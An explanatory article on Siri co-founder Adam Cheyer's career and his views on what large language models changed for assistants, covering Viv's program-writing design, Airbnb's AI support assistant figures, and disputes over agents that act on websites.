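# Adam Cheyer on large language models, ChatGPT and the future of assistants

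## Adam Cheyer's career from Siri to Airbnb

Adam Cheyer is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Siri, the startup whose voice assistant Apple bought in 2010 and put on the iPhone in 2011. An assistant is software that takes a request in ordinary language and answers it or carries it out. Cheyer later co-founded Viv Labs, which Samsung bought for its own assistant, Bixby, and GamePlanner.AI, which Airbnb bought in 2023. He then spent a little under two years at Airbnb as vice president of AI Experience.

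Cheyer has often discussed ChatGPT in interviews and on stage since OpenAI released it in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions and write. He thinks these models go beyond anything he expected to see in his lifetime, but that the assistants companies have built on them lack things his own products had in 2010. That complaint is hard to judge without knowing what those products did and what became of them.

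### From a 1993 prototype to an iPhone app

Cheyer dates his idea of an assistant to 1993, when he worked at SRI International, a research institute in California. People still loaded software onto their PCs from discs, and he had not yet seen a web browser. He expected that companies would one day offer content and services from computers all over the world, and that people would need a way to find and use them. In *Hey Siri, who made you?*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, he told host Rana el Kaliouby that he had thought everyone would have an assistant for this, and that web pages and links had not occurred to him. Users would state what they wanted to know or do, and the assistant would work out which machines could help, route information between them, return the result and learn from the exchange.

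He built a working version that year with colleagues including David Martin and Luc Julia. *Hey Siri, tell us about your creator* (2017), an article in The Justice, the student newspaper of Brandeis University, where Cheyer studied, also names the SRI researcher Phil Cohen as a partner in the work. The prototype could combine services whose makers had never arranged to work together. Cheyer says he still doesn't see that ability today, though he grants that newer systems are starting to develop it.

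Cheyer then tinkered with the idea on the side for about fifteen years. Meanwhile, SRI developed an office assistant called CALO, and other SRI staff were hearing from phone carriers and handset makers that customers found mobile data services too hard to use. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) traces the basic Siri concept to the meeting of these two efforts. For Cheyer, the trigger was the iPhone. He reckoned in 2007 that within two years every other handset maker and carrier would be desperate for something to compete with it, and that his assistant could fill that need.

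He founded the company that year with Dag Kittlaus, who became chief executive, and Tom Gruber. Menlo Ventures and Morgenthaler Ventures led an $8.5 million funding round in October 2008 and another of $15.5 million in November 2009, according to Xconomy. The app came out on February 4, 2010, for the iPhone 3GS only. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, called a few weeks later. Cheyer recalls in Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri* that the founders told Jobs they had no interest in a deal if Siri was to become "a feature hidden away". News of the sale to Apple broke on April 28, although the product had been conceived for Apple's rivals to use against it.

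### How the original Siri worked

The founders called Siri a "do engine". They used to say that people should go to it to get something done, as they would go to a search engine to find a web page. Software of this kind is now called an *agent*, which is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools, websites or other programs.

The first difficulty was understanding the request. Cheyer's standard example, which he gave on stage in Freethink's *Siri co-founder*, is "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston." A person understands this immediately, but a computer that holds millions of words, business names and place names has to allow for "book" as a verb or an object, American cities named Book and Star, and 13 Bostons. Nearly every word is ambiguous, and the ambiguities multiply when the words are combined.

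Siri handled this by dividing the world into subject areas, such as restaurants, films, taxis and event tickets, with a module for each. The restaurant module has slots only for a place, a time, a number of people and a rating. "Four-star" fits the rating slot, so the city of Star can be ruled out. The team wrote the modules in what it called *active ontologies*. In computing, an ontology is a formal map of the things in a subject and the relations between them. For example, a restaurant has a location and a cuisine, and a reservation has a restaurant, a time and a party size. An active ontology attaches processing rules to each point on the map, so the same structure that describes restaurants also interprets the sentence and selects the next action.

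Marc Weber, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, interviewed the founders in 2013 on the condition that the museum publish nothing until they agreed. In *Secrets of Siri*, Weber describes active ontologies as a language that Cheyer's team developed with its chief scientist, Didier Guzzoni, to create modules and run them in one framework. The main aim was to run the modules together. In Weber's example, an agent that finds a highly rated restaurant without consulting a mapping service may get the user their Pad Thai too late. Gruber compared the whole job to assembling a 747.

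To act, Siri then relied on APIs. An API is a defined channel through which one program can request live data or an action from another company's system, such as checking whether a table is free at seven and then reserving it. The user could book a restaurant, call a cab or buy a ticket to a Warriors basketball game by voice. Siri also kept track of the conversation, so after asking for a table for three at 7:00, a user could add "make it 8:00" to change the request. It could not talk about anything outside its subject areas, and Cheyer freely concedes that it was never the "knowledge engine" that an LLM is.

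Siri's business plan was to earn commissions on sales. A search engine earns money from advertisers who hope a click will lead to a sale, but an assistant can complete the sale itself. A hotel could therefore pay Siri a commission on each completed booking, which Weber notes would have been far higher than the price of an advertisement.

### What Apple kept and what it dropped

Apple kept the conversational interface when it launched Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Siri could take a loosely worded request for somewhere good to eat nearby, make an appointment, dial a number and tell a joke. Weber calls it an Apple-centric version of the startup's first product and writes that Apple built only part of the plan for a general "do engine". Apple dropped the idea of an assistant that would connect users to many outside services and earn commissions from them. Fifteen years later, most people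 use Siri for things like alarms and music, according to *They created Siri before Apple bought it*, a CNN story carried by KSL.

Cheyer has said the old app was easy to close partly because it was free. He advises founders who hope to sell their company to avoid early revenue, partly because paying customers limit what the buyer can do. If Siri had cost a dollar, he told Pioneers of AI, Apple would have had to keep it going for the people who had just paid. His reasoning is fair, but it also shows a slight drawback of his advice, since the lack of revenue that made the company easier to buy also made it easier for Apple to discard the original app.

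At Apple he ran the AI and server-side engineering for Siri. iClarified reports that some of the team clashed with executives who had less respect for their vision of the product. Kittlaus left around the time of the launch, and Cheyer followed some months later. He has said he thinks he would have stayed if Jobs had lived.

### Viv Labs and GamePlanner.AI

In 2012 Cheyer, Kittlaus and Chris Brigham, who had also been involved with Siri, founded Viv Labs to pursue the original plan again, this time with software that could write a small program for each request. Samsung bought the company in 2016, and parts of Viv remain in its assistant, Bixby. Cheyer says Bixby reaches half a billion devices, from phones and watches to refrigerators. But Samsung promoted Bixby less than Apple had promoted Siri, and in Weber's judgement neither phone maker embraced the idea of an assistant that connects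 other companies' services. Cheyer eventually left Samsung too.

Cheyer was also a founding member and the first developer of the petition site Change.org, and a founder of Sentient, which ran machine learning across a very large pool of computers.

Cheyer and Siamak Hodjat founded GamePlanner.AI in 2020 and kept it out of public view. Hodjat had led the natural language team for Siri at Apple and the largest engineering team for Viv Labs at Samsung. The company was working on tools to help groups make decisions, which had no obvious connection to holiday rentals. Its name didn't indicate what it did, and Cheyer says he made the name up for the press release about the sale.

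Airbnb announced the purchase on November 14, 2023. It was the company's first acquisition since 2019 and its first since going public, according to The Real Deal's *Airbnb acquires AI company for $200M* (2023). Airbnb did not disclose the price, but CNBC, citing people familiar with the deal, put it at just under $200 million for a company of 12 people. Filings that the travel news site Skift examined show that Airbnb paid part of this in stock, with 877,062 shares worth about $104.5 million. The filings listed Cheyer as receiving 337,652 of the shares, worth roughly $40 million at that week's price. A trust connected with Gary Morgenthaler, who had backed Siri, also received shares.

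Cheyer says that Siri, Viv and GamePlanner each sold for around $200 million, and that he aimed for that price. He argues that a single senior vice president at a large company can push through a purchase of that size, while one sceptic can block a billion-dollar deal.

### Chesky's plans and Cheyer's part in them

Brian Chesky, Airbnb's co-founder and chief executive, said in the company's announcement that the GamePlanner team combined "expertise in AI, design, and community", and that together they could develop some of the best interfaces and practical uses for AI. Cheyer similarly said that without great design and what he called community-based intelligence, AI would reach only a fraction of its potential.

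Chesky had been more concrete a week earlier. In *Brian Chesky*, a Fortune interview by Lev-Ram (2023), he described the "Holy Grail" as an AI travel agent that learns who you are and matches you to what you want, rather than asking where and when you are going. Airbnb would build richer customer profiles and use them to suggest trips, perhaps without a search box. He called this work "applied AI" and said Airbnb would not do basic AI research or develop its own language models.

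Chesky explained the strategy at more length on an earnings call on February 13, 2024. He compared language models and the chips that run them to a city's roads and bridges, which Airbnb would leave to OpenAI, Google and Meta. He compared applications to cars, and said Airbnb could excel in this "application layer". According to Airbnb's *Earnings Call Transcript*, he argued that the models were probably underused because ChatGPT and Google still presented them through the kind of interface people had used in the 2000s and 2010s. He said a better interface would let Airbnb grow from a single line of business into many, as Amazon had grown from books to everything. Skift (2024) described the possible result as an app that acts as "the ultimate concierge". Chesky promised very big announcements before the end of the year.

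The complaint about interfaces is very close to Cheyer's own, and he may have influenced it. Chesky told the analysts only that the purchase would accelerate work already under way. Airbnb said the team would speed up "select AI projects" and integrate its tools into the platform, without specifying which projects. Cheyer's title is better documented than his work. Speakers Inc's *Adam Cheyer* (2025), a speaker-bureau biography from February of that year, lists him as VP of AI Experience. Airbnb expanded into tours and individual services in 2025, and it built a customer-support agent that draws on 13 AI models, as Chesky told Fortune (2025), but crediting Cheyer with either would be a guess.

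Cheyer most likely left Airbnb in summer 2025. Freethink still introduced him as a vice president of the company on May 29, 2025. In the Pioneers of AI episode, he told el Kaliouby that he had "quietly stepped away six months ago" to rest and travel, and that he was only starting to think about what to do next. The episode came out on February 18, 2026, which would put his departure in August 2025. But el Kaliouby also asked whether he had a goal for the new year, so they probably recorded it around the turn of the year, which would mean he left in June or July.

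Airbnb's AI work has continued without him. In January 2026 the company hired Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led generative AI at Meta, as its chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026). By June, Chesky was planning a separate AI venture, according to Fortune's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to start a new AI company* (2026).

### Cheyer's interest, and where he has spoken

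Cheyer told el Kaliouby that Siri and Viv were "more agentic than any system we have today", but he is a founder comparing his own work with competitors'. Much of the supporting testimony also comes from people who were involved. Norman Winarsky, who told Big Technology that the original Siri was meant to take actions such as buying a theatre ticket or a hotel room, helped lay out the plan at SRI. Weber is a museum curator, but Weber's history draws on interviews with the founders and their investors.

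Money comes into it as well. Cheyer argues that today's agents treat service providers badly, travel companies among them, and he took a large part of his last payout in the shares of a travel company. None of this makes him wrong. The 2010 app was public, and anyone with the right iPhone could try it, so his account of what it did deserves a good deal of trust. His comparisons with current products need more care, because those products change within months and he has repeated some of the same examples for years. The date of each statement therefore matters. The main ones are:

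- **May 2023:** the Voicebot Podcast, episode 324, on assistants and ChatGPT, six months before the Airbnb deal. Voicebot's *Airbnb CEO Hints at Generative AI Plans* refers back to it.
- **About 2024:** a second interview with the Computer History Museum, for a chatbot exhibit that opened that November.
- **May 29, 2025:** the Freethink stage conversation with Peter Leyden in San Francisco, while Cheyer was at Airbnb.
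- **Late 2025:** the Digital Disruption podcast, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Adam Cheyer Discusses*, where he speaks of "glaring missing parts" in current AI.
- **February 18, 2026:** Pioneers of AI, after he had left Airbnb.
- **April 23, 2026:** the Sidecar Sync podcast, with his son Noah, in Nagarajan and Mejias (2026), *How Siri’s Co-Creator Predicts the Next AI Wave*.
- **September 14, 2026:** the CNN story, from an interview in August, published on the day Apple began to release its rebuilt Siri.

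## What language models changed: understanding and general knowledge

Cheyer says two problems held back assistants before language models. The words in a request were ambiguous, and computers lacked the common sense to know what the request involved. He expected the field to get better at handling ambiguity over time, but he had no idea how anyone would give computers common sense. In the May 2023 Voicebot interview *Adam Cheyer Co-founder of Siri and Viv Labs*, he said ChatGPT had "melted my mind". He used the same phrase two years later when he explained to Freethink why ChatGPT had surprised him so much.

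### Ambiguity and common sense

The original Siri interpreted "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston" by fitting the words into the slots of its restaurant module, but this worked only for subjects the team had covered. Cheyer gave Info-Tech Research Group the example of a user who asks how many hairs a grasshopper has on its leg. Siri had no module for insects, so it might have searched for nearby restaurants called Grasshopper.

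A language model doesn't need a module for each subject. Its training text has far more sentences about booking tables, flights and rooms than about the city of Book, so the surrounding words make one reading far likelier than the other. In most English text, "Boston" refers to the city in Massachusetts, so the model will normally assume that too. This is a good guess, but someone who lives near one of the country's 12 other Bostons would have to say so, or the assistant would need their location.

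A computer that has picked the right meaning still needs general knowledge to act on it. People know that restaurants have opening hours and can fill up, and that you reserve a table by phoning or clicking a button. Cheyer called getting all such knowledge into a computer "the holy grail". Researchers had spent decades trying to type it in by hand. The best-known attempt, Cyc, began in 1984, and its staff wrote millions of facts and rules in formal logic. Cheyer thought this approach could never scale. Siri had avoided the problem by covering only a few subjects.

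### From predicting words to a model of the world

Developers train a language model by having it guess the next word of a passage, comparing the guess with the real word, and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the real word becomes slightly likelier next time. They repeat this over trillions of words. Cheyer calls the result a "super autocomplete". At the Freethink event he gave the host, Peter Leyden, the words "John hit the", and Leyden said "ball". "Wall" would also have been a good answer, and Cheyer said "penguin" was probably on the list of possible next words, but a long way down.

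Finishing that sentence takes little knowledge of the world, but other sentences need more. Suppose a story says that a couple reached a restaurant an hour after the kitchen closed, found nothing else open and went to bed. If the next words are "still very", then "hungry" is a much better guess than "full". A program that only counted which words tend to follow "very" couldn't use the story to choose between them. Some internal representation of what kitchens are for and what happens to people who miss dinner would help. Training strengthens whatever improves the predictions, so it should tend to produce such representations without anyone designing them.

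This is what Cheyer means when he says a model of the whole world "fell out as a side effect". It would solve both of his problems at once, because knowing that restaurants take reservations also helps identify "book" as a verb.

He adds that nobody expected this, which is a slight overstatement. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI speculated in their paper on the early model GPT-2 that a large enough model would learn to carry out tasks that appear in its training text, because this would help it predict the text. But Cheyer, who had worked in AI since the 1980s, told Leyden it was the biggest shock of his life.

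Cheyer at first thought a language model could produce a love poem word by word without knowing what love means, because it was only using probabilities. He then decided he was wrong. He thinks a model knows everything about love and can connect it with history, poetry or physics, but does not understand love as a person does, because it can't feel.

Cheyer uses "understand" to mean grasping a concept and how it relates to others, and he leaves experience out of it. People can test that kind of understanding by asking questions. If they ask a current model why a widower might keep paying for his late wife's phone line, it will probably suggest that he wants to hear her voicemail greeting. No such question would establish whether the model feels anything. Cheyer treats it as obvious that it doesn't, and most people would agree, but he offers no argument for it.

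### Gruber's objection

Cheyer's Siri co-founder Tom Gruber came to nearly the opposite conclusion at about the same time. In *Language Savants*, a short speech to chief executives in early 2023, Gruber (2023) called chatbots "genius at language play and idiotic in other realms of intelligence". He granted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could pass a law exam on the first try, but said such a system has no idea what is true or false, or why it says what it does. He didn't call its false statements lies, because the system doesn't know they are false. His main worry was that people would use it to produce convincing falsehoods without limit, and so erode the trust that markets, elections and the press depend on.

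The two founders disagree less than they seem to. Cheyer is discussing whether a model understands concepts, and Gruber whether it keeps track of which statements are true. A model can understand very well what a hotel is and still invent one that doesn't exist. Gruber also expected bigger models to solve problems people can't, which is hard to reconcile with "idiotic". That label suited the chatbots of early 2023 better than today's, which can look things up and check their work before they answer.

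Experiments partly support Cheyer's claim that a program needs a model of the world to predict words accurately. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

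In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the team replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

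Other results count against Cheyer. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, they found streets that do not exist. Its performance got much worse when they added detours. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravity.

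These were small models built for one purpose, so we can't infer from the results how patchy a leading language model's knowledge is. The results do show that a system can predict very well without the right model of what it is predicting. Cheyer seems right that training on text can produce real knowledge of the world. But good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of how a system will handle unexpected situations, which matters a great deal to a company that wants its customers to use one.

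### Simulated empathy

Cheyer makes a similar distinction about empathy. In the Pioneers of AI interview that Masters of Scale published in February 2026, he said language models can create "simulations of empathy", which the software behind the original Siri could not do. He mentioned a study in which assessors compared doctors' written replies to patients with a language model's, scoring both on accuracy and empathy.

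This is probably the work of John Ayers and colleagues (2023), although the details differ a little. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum and that verified physicians had answered there. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. However, the physicians were volunteers writing to strangers, and their replies were about a quarter as long.

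Later studies have had mostly similar results. Alastair Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with health professionals and found that the chatbots scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of them. The raters were often not the patients, and they mostly judged text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and manner.

### Reliability and customer support

Cheyer was much less impressed by how reliable these models were for companies. In his 2025 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said he could not see a great customer-support system built on generative AI anywhere, even though he felt that if ChatGPT can answer questions about anything in the world, questions about a single company ought to be a "no brainer". He thought the technology was a couple of years away from being viable for some jobs of this kind. Guardrails, the limits a company sets on what its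 system may say or do, were still hard to get right. He advised companies to use AI as much as possible internally, under proper procedures, and to be careful about offering it to customers.

The job is harder than it sounds because general knowledge doesn't include a company's current refund rules or the details of your booking, and a plausible wrong answer can be expensive.

Cheyer's employer, Airbnb, was already trying it, though. It began rolling out an AI support assistant in April 2025, while he was still a vice president there. By early May half of its US users had the assistant, according to CX Dive (2025), and Chesky said it had cut the number of people who needed a human agent by 15%. That August, Fortune reported, Chesky told analysts that Airbnb had trained the assistant's specialized models on tens of thousands of customer interactions. By the time Airbnb reported its third-quarter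 results, the assistant could tailor its answers to a user's reservation and cancel the booking or change the dates from the chat. The company said some people now got help in seconds instead of hours, according to ShortTermRentalz.

But this reduced the number of people contacting a human agent by only about 15%. Cheyer's description of customer support was therefore reasonable when he gave it, even for the company he knew best.

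The assistant improved a good deal in 2026. By February, Airbnb had trained it on millions of interactions, according to *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026). Chesky said that support costs per booking fell by about 10% year on year in the first quarter (CX Dive, 2026). Airbnb (2026) put the fall at about 16% in the second quarter, by which time the assistant worked in more than 50 languages. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James put it at 17% for the third, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026).

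The share of cases that the assistant resolves is harder to follow, because the published figures don't all count the same thing:

| Period | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025, US | Fall in people needing a human agent | 15% | CX Dive |
| Third quarter 2025, US | Fall in people needing a human agent | About 15% | ShortTermRentalz |
| February 2026, North America | Support tickets handled without a live specialist | About a third | Willing |
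| First quarter 2026 | Customer inquiries the assistant resolved | Over 40% | CX Dive |
| Second quarter 2026 | Issues starting with the assistant that needed no human | Nearly 45% | Airbnb |
| Second quarter 2026 | All support issues that needed no human | 33% | Morningstar |
| Third quarter 2026 | All support issues that needed no human | About 40% | Morningstar |

Measured against all support issues, the assistant's share rose from 33% in the second quarter to about 40% in the third. The second-quarter figure of 45% leaves out people who never used the assistant, so comparing it with the 40% doesn't show that the assistant got worse. Together, the two second-quarter figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of issues started with the assistant.

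These are the company's own counts, and some customers whose issues never reached a human agent may have given up. Lower costs don't rule this out, since customers who give up cost little to serve. Customer satisfaction is a better guide, and Airbnb's chief financial officer, Ellie Mertz, told Fortune (2026) that the assistant had improved those scores. But about 60% of issues still needed a person after a year and a half of work. Airbnb had also not yet extended the assistant to phone calls in the US, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026).

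Airbnb also ignored the order that Cheyer recommends. According to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026), Chesky began with customer service because he considered it "the hardest problem in AI", while most competitors started with search. The company instead limited the risk by starting with some of its American users and expanding from there, with human agents taking the cases the assistant couldn't resolve. Cheyer's advice looks too cautious for a company with those advantages, though it still makes sense for one with few past cases to train on and nobody to take over when the system fails. His estimate that the technology was a couple of years away, or due in about 2027, has held up better. At Airbnb's recent pace, the assistant could be resolving more than half of all issues by then.

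## What assistants lack: taking actions and terms for service providers

Airbnb's support assistant can cancel a booking because Airbnb runs the booking system. A general assistant would have to take actions like this at thousands of companies its maker doesn't own, and Cheyer thinks nobody has worked out how.

Cheyer told Info-Tech Research Group in 2025 that AI assistants were missing three things. They need a better interface than text chat, and a design that can complete tasks as well as answer questions, which he calls *doing* and *knowing*. They also need an *ecosystem*, his term for a marketplace where outside companies connect their services to an assistant on terms that suit both the companies and the users.

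Cheyer says the industry has to solve all of these problems together. Suppose OpenTable, which takes restaurant reservations, is considering joining an assistant. It will want diners to see its name and log in to their OpenTable accounts, so it can't agree on commercial terms without also settling what appears on the screen and who handles the transaction. If it dislikes the terms, it can withhold its live data, and then the assistant can't book a table through it, no matter how good the language model is. Cheyer hoped for a solution within ten years but did not expect one within the next year.

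### Knowing and doing

Cheyer uses "knowing" to mean answering from information somebody has already collected, such as a model's training text or a search engine's index. "Doing" means changing something in the world, such as by booking a table or buying a ticket. For that, the assistant needs a live API to check availability, a login that identifies the user, a means of payment, and a provider willing to deal with it.

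People combine the two without noticing. Cheyer's example is a request for a table at the restaurant that a Heisman Trophy winner from Pittsburgh owns. (The Heisman goes each year to the best player in American college football.) An assistant might handle it like this:

1. Work out who the player is. Tony Dorsett won the award at the University of Pittsburgh in 1976, but "from Pittsburgh" could also mean someone who grew up there.
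2. Search the web for a restaurant he owns now, since restaurants close and change hands after a model's training ends.
3. Ask the restaurant's reservation system which tables are free.
4. Book one in the user's name, with a card if the restaurant wants a deposit.
5. Keep the confirmation, so that the user can change the booking later.

The assistant needs only knowledge until it reaches the reservation system, and from there on it also needs the restaurant's cooperation. Mistakes are also more serious at that point, because booking the wrong place may lose the user a deposit, whereas a chatbot that invents a restaurant wastes only a minute of their time. Cheyer seems to have made up the example as he spoke, and the restaurant in it may not exist.

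Cheyer also divides memory into knowing and doing. He told Masters of Scale that he had asked ChatGPT about a food he didn't recognise, and it added that the food would go well with the buttery, oaky chardonnays he likes. He was pleased, and counts this as knowing. Memory for doing would let him book a table and later ask to move it to 8:00. The assistant would have to find the booking, prove it was acting for him and check that 8:00 was free. An outdated note about his taste in wine does little harm, but if the record of a booking is out of date, four people could arrive at a restaurant that has given away their table. He thinks users should be able to see and control what an assistant remembers in both cases.

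Cheyer's claim about architecture is less convincing. He told Info-Tech that products like OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a user's behalf, were an attempt to "force fit" doing into a system designed for knowing, and he pointed out that the P in GPT stands for "pre-trained". But a model whose training ended months ago can still call an API to get current information. Cheyer partly concedes this when he says that a model can "call a few tools". Whether a restaurant offers an API and lets the assistant use it has little to do with how the model was trained.

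### How Viv wrote a program for each request

Cheyer built his own design for an assistant that takes actions at Viv Labs. The company's founders thought Siri was limited because it could do only what someone had explicitly programmed it to do, according to 9to5Mac's *Former Siri team working on radically new virtual personal assistant*. Siri could handle a request that combined two services in a new way only if a programmer had already thought of that combination.

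Viv instead asked service providers to describe the actions they offered. The developer tools for Samsung's Bixby, which grew out of Viv, show how this works. A provider lists its actions, what information each one needs and what it returns. A booking action, for instance, might need a restaurant, a time and a party size, and return a reservation. When a request comes in, the software starts from the result the user wants and works backwards. It needs a restaurant to make the booking, and the owner's name to find the restaurant. It continues until the request or the user's profile supplies everything missing, then joins the actions into a short program and runs it. Cheyer says Viv wrote such a program for every request, in 50 milliseconds.

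The whole plan exists before the assistant spends any money, so the software can detect that the party size is missing and prompt the user for it. Agents built on language models more often take one step, look at the result and choose the next. This handles surprises better but creates more chances for error. Viv was limited to services that somebody had described to it. Cheyer also concedes that APIs are "pretty rigid", even for software that writes its own code to use them.

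Cheyer told Info-Tech that Viv had solved his three problems "to some extent", and he blames marketing for its lack of commercial success on Samsung's devices, which is consistent with the report of weak promotion. But developers also have little reason to build for an assistant that few people use, which leaves it with few services to attract more users. A marketplace that hasn't attracted both developers and users has not really solved the ecosystem problem, even if its software works.

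### The argument over agents that use websites

An agent can use a company's website as a customer would, without needing a deal with the company. Cheyer told Masters of Scale that he hates "that whole approach," in which the agent looks at the page, picks a button or a box, clicks or types, waits for the page to load and looks again.

Cheyer objects partly on technical grounds. A booking can take dozens of these rounds, where an API might need one or two exchanges, and a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the agent. He also has a commercial objection. A travel company whose visitors are all agents can't show anyone its brand, advertisements or other offers, and customers never get to know it. He asks why any provider would accept this.

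How much a company loses depends on how it earns money. Yelp, which he mentions, sells advertising alongside reviews of local businesses, so it loses money if an agent reads the reviews and ignores the adverts. Uber takes its share of the fare whether a person or an agent orders the ride. It could still lose business, because an assistant that deals with the customer could easily send the next ride to Lyft.

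Cheyer thinks users lose out too. Some people like Lyft and not Uber, and others the reverse. He wants them to control that choice instead of leaving it to an agent that crawls one site or another. This is his easiest complaint to address, since an agent can remember which company someone prefers.

The main argument for website agents is that most companies will never negotiate with an assistant's maker. A small restaurant may have a booking page but no API that outsiders can use. Cheyer has wanted an ecosystem since 1993, but an agent that can use any website can work without one.

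These agents have also improved quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator scored 38% on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. In March 2026, it reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test. People score about 72%. Cheyer's technical objection is getting weaker, though an agent that fails a quarter of its tasks is still too unreliable for buying plane tickets.

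Agents have made even faster progress on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the index covers only finished work, such as a design or an animation, so the agent never has to log in to someone else's shop, spend a customer's money or persuade a hotel to accept its booking. The rise is good evidence that agents can handle long and difficult jobs, but we can infer very little from it about whether they can complete a purchase.

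It's also doubtful that website agents can do without the permission of the companies whose sites they use. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop for its user. Amazon argued that such agents must identify themselves and that a store may turn them away. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, because Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the ruling on hold. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, website agents will need the consent of large companies, as Cheyer has long said.

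### Could ChatGPT act in 2025?

When people call ChatGPT a hundred times better than Siri, Cheyer likes to list things ChatGPT can't do. He told Info-Tech that Siri could tell his wife he was going to be late, play his workout playlist or reserve a table, and that ChatGPT couldn't do any of these. Later in the interview, he mentioned a post from the day before about an OpenAI product buying a pizza. He wasn't impressed, and said Siri had done that in 2008 (presumably in a prototype, since the app came out in 2010).

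The pizza example somewhat weakens the list. In January 2025 OpenAI had released Operator, which could order groceries or book a table through a website. At first only Americans who paid $200 a month could use it, so Cheyer's description was accurate for nearly everyone else. In July OpenAI built the same ability into ChatGPT for subscribers on cheaper plans. By early October, it was out of date to say without qualification that ChatGPT couldn't book or buy things. Americans could buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat, and Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify had apps there.

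He nevertheless repeated the playlist example to Masters of Scale around the turn of the year, when Spotify had been in ChatGPT for a few months. He had a point, because listeners still went to Spotify's own app to hear the music. His example of texting his wife, however, shows Apple's advantage in controlling the phone. Apple lets Siri send messages from an iPhone but doesn't give other companies' assistants the same freedom, so even a rival with an architecture perfectly suited to taking actions would face the same restriction.

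The change to ChatGPT's checkout fits Cheyer's views on providers better. OpenAI found that its first version did not give merchants enough flexibility, and in March 2026 it went back to letting them use their own checkouts. Airbnb had stayed out of ChatGPT when the apps launched. Chesky told Bloomberg in October 2025 that OpenAI's tools for connecting to other companies weren't "quite ready". Cheyer had left Airbnb by then, but he had described the same reluctance among providers.

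### Four Uber rides

ChatGPT can do much more now. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working when their owner is away. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request, which counts as "doing" in Cheyer's sense.

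So far, hardly anyone uses such agents for everyday errands. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries during the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders" there so far. Chesky called the number of Airbnb bookings made through two agents, Instinct and Meta's Muse, "very non-material", out of nearly half a million bookings a day.

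It's early. Dots and Muse had launched only in September, and OpenAI didn't bring dots to ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide until December 2. *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, points out that Uber also didn't reveal how many people had tried to book through an agent and given up.

Still, the Uber figure fits Cheyer's argument poorly, because Uber had consented as one of Operator's launch partners. It also has official connections to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, both of which send the customer back to Uber's own app to finish the booking. This protects what Cheyer says providers care about (the brand, the customer and the screen) but removes most of the convenience. He could fairly reply that this happens when companies settle the terms without solving the other problems.

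Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has a simpler explanation. He said that ordering a ride in the app takes 50 seconds, and that customers can start about three-quarters of trips with one tap because Uber already knows where they are likely to be going. If that is the real reason, even an excellent ecosystem would not shift many rides to assistants. Chesky gave almost the opposite reason for Airbnb. He said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that people want to look at photos, compare homes and decide with the people they're travelling with. Both executives have an interest in these explanations because they would like to keep customers in their own apps, though anyone who has ordered an Uber can check the claim about speed. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are all developing their own AI tools, and early next year Airbnb plans to start releasing an agent that helps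 guests plan trips.

Outside agents may do better with purchases that are slower and less enjoyable. Xu suggested things that take a lot of comparison, or needs the customer hasn't thought of yet. The TV refund would be a good example.

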